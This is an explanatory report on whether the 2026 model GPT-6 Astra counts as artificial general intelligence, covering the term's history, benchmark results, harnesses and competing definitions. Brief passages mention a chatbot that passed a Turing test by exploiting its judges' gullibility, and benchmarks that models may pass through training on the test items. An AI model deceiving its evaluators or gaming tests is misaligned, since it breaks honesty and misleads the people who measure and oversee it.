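# Is a model that passes some tests and fails others artificial general intelligence? Criteria and the limits of anecdotal testing

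## The term AGI and the claims made in September 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence with abilities as broad as a person's. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program, which does only one kind of task. Researchers and companies roughly agree on this definition, but they disagree about which abilities a system must have, how good it must be at them, and how anyone could show that a system qualifies.

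The disagreement intensified on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Astra had helped to prove a new theorem about prime numbers, but it scored lower than rival models on a broad academic exam and below 50% on a test of routine computer work.

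### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that automated factories and armies would make any standoff between great powers unstable, an argument that depended on AI being able to replace people throughout industry and the military. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require a human mind. He added that these systems did not have to be conscious or have any competence beyond what the job required.

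That definition already combines conditions about how powerful the machinery is, what thinking it can do and what work it can take over. A system might well meet one condition and fail another, and much of the present argument is about which of them matters.

The phrase entered the field through a book title, not through Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recounts that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful, broadly capable AI in about 2002, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would cause trouble because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General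 Intelligence". Goertzel found it a little flat but had nothing better. He learned only some years afterwards that Gubrud had already used the term.

One alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair name for a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and that the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the g factor in psychology, the common factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Psychologists infer it because people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others. A machine's abilities need not be correlated in this way.

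Goertzel also acknowledged weaknesses in the name. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, since every system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. The definition of "intelligence" was also unsettled, and Legg had co-written a paper that collects more than seventy definitions of it.

### Breadth and level

The term AGI covers both breadth, the range of tasks a system can take on, and level, how well it performs them. Musser illustrates the difference with two examples in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. It multiplies long numbers faster and more accurately than any person, but it can do almost nothing else. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were broad but weak. They would attempt a poem, a translation or a piece of advice, and often did it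 badly.

Anyone who calls a system AGI therefore has to specify a range of tasks and a level of performance. The range might be everything a human mind can do, everything a person can do at a computer, or only paid work. The level might be that of an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist alive. Two people can agree on every fact about a system's behaviour and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one requires modest ability across a wide range of tasks and the other requires mastery of all of them.

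The expected level seems to have risen over time. The researchers who first took up the term expected machines to pass the human level eventually, and they called what lay beyond it superintelligence. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI really mean superintelligence, or else are asking whether the machine is conscious. Gubrud's paper suggests one reason breadth and level are hard to separate. A machine that reasoned as well as a person would not get tired, would have direct access to calculators and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. On his account, a machine that reached human breadth would probably exceed human performance at once.

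The calculator and the early language model are easy to place because each performs at about the same level on everything it does. A system that is far above the human level in some areas and below it in others has no single level. AI researchers call this a jagged profile. How good such a system is depends on the task, and the term AGI doesn't include a rule for combining the results across tasks.

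### Models, harnesses and tests

In this dispute, a model is the trained network itself, such as GPT-6 Astra. By itself it turns an input into an output; it cannot open a web page or look up what it did last week. The harness is the software that lets it do such things by supplying instructions, memory and tools. People always test or use the model and harness together, which is called a system.

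The harness can matter a great deal. OpenAI's launch page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes one example. A model can hold only a limited amount of text in view, and a long programming job fills that space. Older setups then compressed the work so far into a summary, which could lose why an earlier repair had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text. Harness settings also affect scores. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra reached 99.9% in OpenAI's harness and 62.7% in the standard harness of the foundation that runs the test.

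A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its results can be used to compare models if they are tested under the same conditions. Those conditions often differ slightly from ordinary use. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface, and it warns on its page that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because the instructions and tools are not identical. Each published figure is also the best that the model achieved at any effort setting. Someone who tries Astra in ChatGPT is therefore using a system similar, but not identical, to the one in the results table.

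An anecdotal test consists of one task or a few, chosen by a reviewer or user, usually run once and reported as a pass or a failure. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports one such pass from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said Astra could research a complicated chip supply chain and point out a part he had not thought to ask about. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expected failures and promised to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Both men may be right, since a model can notice a gap in a supply chain and still fail a child's puzzle, but neither result would establish how often the model would do the same again.

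### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman's remarks at the briefing were more guarded than its closing slogan. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to around the time of the briefing, and said "it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

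A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had already called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes both phrases from Frederic Lardinois's report for The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Altman had recently called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, Information Age reports.

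OpenAI was even more careful in writing. Its launch page calls Astra the world's most intelligent model but never calls it AGI. Some of the coverage lost these distinctions. The headline *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) presents a hedged opinion as an announcement.

On 6 September, in a reply on X to the head of the company that built OpenAI's campus in Texas, Huang congratulated OpenAI and wrote "AGI has arrived." He noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and promised that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and stood to sell it those additional processors. The article concedes that this doesn't make the statement false, but a claim from an interested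 party needs supporting reasons, and Huang gave only a short timeline from ChatGPT to Astra. He had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

In the remarks reporters quoted, neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold that Astra had met. Brockman stressed the model's skill at operating a computer and announced on X that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate the best models. He did not say that either achievement amounts to AGI.

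Journalists filled the gap with different definitions. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the remarks to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The Next Web wrote that Brockman was using another OpenAI formula, systems "generally smarter than humans". A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. Fox Business notes that Huang and Nvidia have elsewhere described AGI as an AI that earns top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests. That definition, at least, could be checked, but Huang's post does not refer to it.

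### Astra's results at launch

OpenAI published several dozen scores alongside the model, and four of them show how uneven its performance is. The comparison columns give scores for Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and for Anthropic's rival model Claude Fable 5.1.

| Benchmark | What it measures | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
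| AutomationBench | Computer workflows in professional settings | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Specialists' questions from many academic subjects | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several benchmarks | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra has solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest section of a collection of mathematics problems. These problems are well beyond what most trained mathematicians could solve outside their own speciality. OpenAI also used Astra to help prove a new result, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 186 apart. The best previous figure was 240.

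AutomationBench is closer to office work. OpenAI's forum post *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* groups it with benchmarks for "computer workflow tasks across professions". Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score and beat every other model listed, but still scored below 50%. Enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite this result accurately.

Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge and reasoning across the academic disciplines. The page gives scores for four models, and the lowest is that of Astra, the model behind the announcement of an "AGI era". The only broad composite in Astra's launch table is the Artificial Analysis index, which an independent testing firm computes from a range of benchmarks. Astra scored barely above its predecessor on that index and below three Claude models.

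Changing the test items can change a score as much as changing the subject. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the older flaws might have appeared in models' training data, so it assembled a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. The drop is hard to interpret because some of the newer flaws may not allow the required attack under the test's rules.

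These percentages also do not share a scale. Astra's scores of 97.6% in mathematics and 41.4% in office workflows do not show that it is superhuman at one and subhuman at the other, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the results table compares Astra only with five other models. Calling the profile jagged in the strict sense requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. The launch page mentions a human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 but gives none for the four benchmarks above.

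Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned the phrase "generally smarter than humans" in comments to Information Age. She asked which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with what tools. Her questions concern whether AGI should mean broad competence of the kind that current models already show, a full set of human mental abilities, efficient learning of new tasks, or the capacity to do most paid work. Choosing one of these criteria would still leave open what evidence could show that a system meets it because, as Johnson also said, a high benchmark score establishes strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself establish a new category of intelligence.

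## The case that current models already qualify

Rebecca Johnson asked which humans the phrase "generally smarter than humans" refers to. One answer, published seven months before Astra's release, is to compare models with individual people. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a Comment article in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, makes that comparison and concludes that the large language models of early 2026 were already generally intelligent. The four work across philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. If they are right, Astra was not the first generally intelligent model.

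### No person can do everything

The argument starts from an informal definition, under which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Chen and colleagues assume that people meet this definition. They point out that no individual knows everything or solves every problem, and that even specialists have gaps in their own fields. A standard that required perfection, or competence at every mental task, would exclude everyone. Since people are the clearest example of general intelligence, such a standard must be wrong.

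Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, reports that the authors require breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They also do not require a system to surpass people or to work the way a brain does.

The words "a human" can mean any one person or the best person available for each task. Nobody expects a number theorist to match physicists at physics, but the second reading requires a system to match both, as well as the best lawyers and translators, which no person can do. Chen says the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence in this way. Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam is weak compared with a panel of specialists from every subject, but probably strong compared with any one of them.

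The argument is weaker against a third reading. A commenter on the forum post *AGI is Here* proposed that an AGI must beat half of the human participants on every task the testers can define. Few people would meet that standard. If twenty abilities were independent, only about one person in a million would be above the median in all twenty, and although human abilities are correlated, the real share would still be small. But the commenter also offered a simpler rule, that a system is narrow if there is even one computer task that a typical person can do and it cannot. Most people can do nearly all the things that nearly everyone can do, so a standard made of such tasks would not exclude people in general. Toby Walsh had this kind of task in mind when he promised to eat his hat, so pointing out that nobody has mastered every academic discipline does not answer him.

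Other critics reject the assumption that people have general intelligence at all. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much in culture, schooling and access to tools for "human level" to have a fixed meaning, and that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) also denies that there is a standard or average human capability, and recommends comparing profiles of separate abilities. Chen and colleagues call the view that nobody has general intelligence coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Their summary is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Someone who denies that humans possess general intelligence can accept this statement and still believe that AGI does not exist.

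### Three levels of evidence

To show that models meet a reasonable standard, and not only that some standards are too strict, Chen and colleagues point to behaviour. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their reasoning that people judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines the same way. On this view, evidence accumulates even though no single test is conclusive.

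They sort that evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level, named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should try to pass as human in a text conversation, includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study reported by UC San Diego researchers in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real people. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

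According to Chen and colleagues, leading models had reached the first two levels by early 2026. They do not require the third, because very few people reach it. Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did only what he could do himself, but faster. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, this complaint sounds more like praise, because a system that could do whatever one accomplished researcher can do would easily meet a standard based on one person's abilities.

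The weak point is the step from exam results to general ability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge this in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), which reaches the same conclusion as Chen and colleagues. A person who passes a well-made law exam is probably also competent at related questions the exam left out. A model's pass supports a narrower conclusion, because its developers may have tuned its training to the exact types of question on the exam. A commenter on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) made a related point, arguing that what one person can master is a low bar for a system with vast stores of data, memory and computing power. This doesn't disqualify the system, since the question is what it can do, not the resources it uses. But breadth of knowledge is weaker evidence of general ability in a model, because a model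 trained on much of the internet can get further by recall than a person, who could hardly pass exams in thirty subjects by memory alone.

### The argument from open-ended tasks

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, distinguish narrow from general systems by whether engineers had to foresee the task, and they base their case on this distinction rather than on exams. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, was built to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments, and Deep Blue was built to play chess. Even systems trained on many tasks were limited to the ones their engineers had chosen. A large language model can attempt a task that a user has just described, even if its engineers did not foresee it.

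This ability is called in-context learning, because the model learns the task from the text it is given while the network stays unchanged. The user may give a few worked examples or only a description. One example in the essay is an invented word, "equiantonyms", for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. A user can define the word and ask for examples, and the model can try to produce them even though no engineer prepared it for the request. Agüera y Arcas told MIT's Poggio Lab that he changed his mind about machine intelligence in 2021, when he saw LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, apply newly defined concepts and write short working functions that were not in its training data. He called it "really dumb" by later standards, but thought the remaining progress was a matter of scale and adjustment.

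On this account, AGI can be quite bad at some things. The models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare them to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for any kind of calculation. The comparison explains why a flaw need not count against generality. But ENIAC carried out the instructions it accepted, except when it broke down, while a language model accepts almost any instruction, whether or not it can carry it out. The essay describes general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes or no, and it claims competence only at information tasks that people can pose and answer in words and whose results they can measure.

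In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas went further, telling Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The expression echoes a term in computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it can be adapted to solve every other problem in the class. Predicting the next word well across every kind of text takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so he argues that mastering language gives a model a much wider capacity. In people, however, brain damage can destroy the ability to speak and understand words but leave the ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and reasoning do not separate cleanly in a model, and that models can use other programs where they are weak.

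Computer scientists prove completeness by showing how to translate one problem into another. Agüera y Arcas has no such proof, only the observation that users can ask a language model for an open-ended range of things. His point about other programs also makes the claim about the whole system rather than the model, because the harness then supplies some of the ability the model lacks. He also sometimes uses "AGI" for something that doesn't exist yet. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay that appeared a week after Musser's article, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. This must be a more demanding sense of the word than the one in which AGI arrived with language.

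### Bodies, goals, memory, data and errors

If models gain general ability through language, we would expect them to be weak where text is a poor guide. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin thinks that AGI's missing piece is the physical world (Liang, 2026, *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*). Chen and colleagues reject the stronger objection that intelligence requires a body, calling it a bias that critics apply only to AI. They write that people would consider an alien that communicated by radio intelligent, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent when he could interact with the world only through text and synthesised speech.

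These cases show that intelligence can exist without movement, but not that it can be general without any experience of acting in the world, which Hawking had had since childhood. In the comments at Daily Nous, Will Conner pointed out that the usual reason for requiring a body is that a generally intelligent system must respond to feedback from its surroundings. Daniel Story noticed that the paper defines AGI by what humans can do, but calls it bias when critics include things humans do with their bodies. A possible reply is that moving a limb is not a cognitive task. That would make the definition consistent, but planning a movement through a crowded room and judging whether a shelf will hold both seem cognitive in the ordinary sense, and a text-only test provides little evidence of either ability.

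Models generally act only when a user sets them a task, and Conner objected that general intelligence might require forming new goals when circumstances change. Chen and colleagues reply by comparing models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers when people came with questions. An oracle could certainly be intelligent, but the comparison assumes that general intelligence doesn't require forming new goals. Coding agents already divide a job into steps and return to earlier ones after a mistake, so the remaining dispute is about who chooses the job.

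Memory is a more practical problem. Melanie Mitchell, in Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, said that current systems lack memory of their own experiences, so each conversation starts afresh unless the system has access to a lasting record. At Daily Nous, the commenter David Duffy answered in the spirit of Chen and colleagues' argument. He compared models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory, and said that such deficits do not stop a person from being generally intelligent. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence requires memory by definition. But severe amnesia also makes it very hard to learn a new job or finish a long project. This narrows the range of tasks a person can take on, which matters if AGI means abilities as broad as a typical person's.

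Agüera y Arcas agrees that there is a gap here. He told the Poggio Lab that a leading model can hold roughly all of *The Lord of the Rings* in view at once, far more than a person can, but that this still isn't long-term memory. Models do worse after a conversation changes direction many times because they don't forget instructions that no longer apply. He considers the problem solvable. Astra's notes and searches in Codex partly solve it at the system level by keeping a record of the work, though the model itself learns nothing from it.

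One objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of training text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but it is less convincing about general intelligence, which most people would take to include the ability to learn a new game. The case for using efficient learning as the test of AGI starts from that idea.

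They argue that an occasional invented fact can't disqualify a model, because people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often state falsehoods with confidence. Critics, however, object mainly to the kind of errors models make. In the Leiter Reports thread, one reader cited a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The models drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot, a mistake that no child who could draw the possum would make. Another reader attributed the fault to image components that developers had added to the language model late, and expected it to disappear within a few years.

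Unfamiliar errors cause practical problems even if they are rare. A commenter at Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are shaky, and that her mistakes will probably be among them, so people who rely on her know what to check. Replying that everyone makes mistakes doesn't solve this problem, because that reply is about the number of mistakes.

### The published replies

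Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes and compare their outputs. In *AI and the human mind*, one of two replies in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box, so behaviour cannot be interpreted in the same way for both. In his view, human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which people formed the concept, and its mechanisms are not fully understood, so no rival explanation of human thinking is available. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically optimising next-word prediction. Vannacci argues that this principle is enough to explain the models' behaviour without any appeal to understanding. He accepts that AGI is possible, but says that establishing it would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain.

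It is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition, because a machine's mechanism produces everything it does. By the same standard, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscience fully explained the brain. The claim that the known principle is enough to explain what models do is also doubtful. Knowing that developers trained a model to predict words does not explain how it solves a particular olympiad problem, any more than knowing about natural selection explains how a person solves it. Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

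The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more careful version of the point at Daily Nous. He imagines a table large enough to list a good reply to every possible input. It would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that where an answer came from is part of the evidence for intelligence, just as a shopper should look more closely at a piece of fruit after hearing that someone has been making convincing imitations. Maudlin accepts that such a table could not exist in practice, so it is not an alternative explanation of how Astra works. But it shows that intelligence and the ability to complete tasks are different ideas. Someone who wants AGI to mean only the ability to complete tasks can agree with Maudlin and keep that definition.

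The other reply came from three long-standing critics, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who set it out at greater length online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition. They say AGI meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, until commercial interests encouraged weaker versions based on benchmarks or economic value. That history is too simple, because Gubrud's 1997 definition already included the work that machines could take over. But the requirement of competence in new situations is old, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept it too.

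Their second objection is that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and that developers can train for them. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test years ago by exploiting conversational cues and the gullibility of its judges. They also cite a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues in which medical models kept their accuracy when key information was missing from the questions, and became unstable when the questions changed slightly. These results weaken the argument from the expert level, because they suggest that a model can answer correctly without using the medical evidence, by relying on features of the question that would not be present in a clinic.

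The third charge is that models and people can give similar answers but judge in different ways. In an experiment on rating news sources, models often agreed with human evaluators on the classification. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict, but models tended to give a confident verdict even when the material contained explicit signs of uncertainty. This finding is relevant to the reply about errors because it concerns whether a system can tell when it might be wrong.

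Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to disappointing returns for firms and small productivity gains, citing one economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Chen and colleagues had already said that profitability is not a measure of intelligence, and firms can be slow to use a capable tool. The critics also describe AI's mathematical successes up to that point as fast search and recombination of existing techniques, applied to isolated open problems. They wrote this before Astra helped prove the new theorem about prime numbers.

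### Gaps that every copy shares

The most serious problem with the argument from human imperfection is that human gaps differ from machine gaps. A physicist who speaks no Mandarin could learn it but has usually lacked the time or need, and plenty of other people do speak it. Human gaps vary from person to person, and teaching or practice can fill many of them. A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, identical in every copy. If Astra lacks an ability, every copy lacks it, and none will learn from repeated failure unless OpenAI trains the model again.

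A list of what a person can do today understates their general intelligence because it leaves out everything they could learn. The same list for a model may be nearly complete. If we excuse both the person's gaps and the model's because nobody can do everything, we confuse not having learned something with being unable to learn it.

Comparing a model with one person also requires deciding what counts as one model. A commenter at Leiter Reports saw no natural line between two versions of GPT, or between two users' conversations with the same version. The choice affects the comparison. A single conversation can adapt to what the user explains, but by default it starts without anything learned in earlier ones. The model as a whole serves millions of people at once, and its weaknesses appear wherever anyone uses it.

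In-context learning gives defenders a partial answer. If a model can follow an unfamiliar procedure once a user explains it, its earlier failure was closer to ignorance than to inability, and a harness that saves the explanation can prevent the same failure later. Retraining fills other gaps, as Astra's gain over its predecessor on AutomationBench shows, but OpenAI's engineers made that improvement, and the result was a different model.

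People also have shared, permanent gaps. Nobody can keep a thousand-page novel in mind word for word or, in Chen and colleagues' example, control eight arms independently as an octopus does. These limits never count against human generality because the definition takes its list of tasks from what humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to human-centred definitions for this reason. So a lasting gap shared by every copy of a model can disqualify it only if the gap is in an ability that the definition requires and persists after instruction that would be enough for a person. Judging Astra's failures on AutomationBench therefore requires checking whether separate runs fail on the same workflows, and whether they still fail after the kind of demonstration that a new employee would get.

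## The case that a missing mental ability disqualifies a model

Deciding whether a lasting gap disqualifies a model requires a list of the abilities that general intelligence includes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the psychology of human intelligence and defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with 32 co-authors. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop the theory behind the list, and Gary Marcus, who later joined the reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*.

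Hendrycks and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, compare a model with one person rather than with the combined knowledge of every expert. They leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, and economic value because a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. Chen and colleagues treat success on varied, difficult tasks as evidence of general ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues think a system can succeed at such tasks by using a strength to get around a weakness. They therefore test the component abilities separately, often with questions that people find easy. The AI systems of 2025 could solve only about half of these tests, although the best were good enough at mathematics and programming to earn olympiad gold medals.

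### From test scores to mental abilities

The theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll, after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It came from factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining why people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. Researchers give many tests to a large group of people and calculate the correlation between each pair. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the g factor to Charles Spearman, who proposed it in 1904 to explain why these correlations are positive. In human data, g typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation in scores.

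Much of the remaining variation also has a pattern. Suppose g has a weight of 0.7 on a vocabulary test and 0.6 on a general-knowledge quiz. If nothing else connected the two tests, their scores would correlate at 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If the real correlation is 0.60, the tests probably share something besides g. When a whole group of tests shares something in this way, researchers infer a broad ability, such as acquired knowledge. They infer narrow abilities, such as knowledge of English usage, from tighter clusters within the group. Carroll's 1993 survey of such studies arranged the results in three levels, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. Since the late 1990s, publishers have revised almost all the major intelligence tests along these lines.

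A factor summarises correlations and need not correspond to a single mechanism. Krakauer explains that some psychologists identify g with a real property of the brain, such as processing speed, while others think it appears because every test draws on several overlapping processes. Even for people, the statistics alone do not show which explanation is right.

### The ten abilities and their pass marks

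Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten, each worth 10 points out of 100. They divided each ability into smaller parts and set a threshold for most parts, so a near miss often earns no points. The table lists one pass mark for each ability and the scores they reported for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | What it includes | Example of a pass mark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
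|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | Top grade in US Advanced Placement exams in two sciences | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, usage | 4 out of 6 on graduate-admission essay questions | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | Over 90% on competition algebra | 4 | 10 |
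| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, reading other minds, planning, adaptation | 90th percentile of people on a pattern-completion test | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | Over 90% on a test of spatial memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, stories and procedures | Recalling 90% of a word list after 48 hours' worth of experience | 0 | 0 |
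| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | Under 5% invented answers on factual questions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | Over 80% on each of five visual reasoning tests | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | Transcribing clear speech with under 5.83% of words wrong | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple timed tasks | Matching the average well-educated adult | 3 | 3 |
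| Total | | | 27 | 57 |

The definition is a set of task descriptions, not a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, and two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a high score on a named dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They also want graders to reword the questions, because a developer may have trained its model on the originals.

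*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) attributes GPT-5's gains mainly to handling images and sound, working with much more text at once, and improving at mathematics. Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors. Some of the points GPT-5 lost for reasoning may have been due to trouble interpreting images. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures, which put them above most people.

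Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned a point for storing new memories. In these tests, a grader shows the model some faces with names, a limerick or a made-up cipher, then asks for the material again in a new session after the equivalent of days of other activity. The models' networks did not change after training, so nothing from the first session remained in them. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every other gap, but thought this one needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

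### Measurements from 2026

By December 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* was advertising a dashboard that tracks the industry's progress towards AGI by this definition. But in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The evidence for newer models comes from tests of some of the same abilities, and no one can combine those results into a comparable total.

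The gap in adaptation has probably closed. GPT-5 failed the adaptation part of the reasoning section, which uses a card-sorting task where the player must infer a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong" and notice when the rule changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues considered ARC-AGI-3 a related challenge, since its players also have to work out unfamiliar rules as they go. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the game levels. It is hard to see how a system that couldn't adapt could do that, though nobody has published Astra's card-sorting score.

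Models have a mixed record in vision. Khoja and Hiscott found that models easily understood photographs of natural scenes but had trouble with screenshots and diagrams. Astra does much better on such images than its predecessor. OpenAI reports that it scored 92.7% at locating items in screenshots, up from 76.9%, and 0.84 out of 1 at transcribing printed string quartets, up from 0.19. Spatial understanding is further behind. In the MindCube test, a model sees a few views of a scene and must work out what lies where, including parts that are out of sight. GPT-5 scored 59.7%. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI put people at about 95% on a sample of the questions and the leading models "far lower". Astra came out after that and could score higher.

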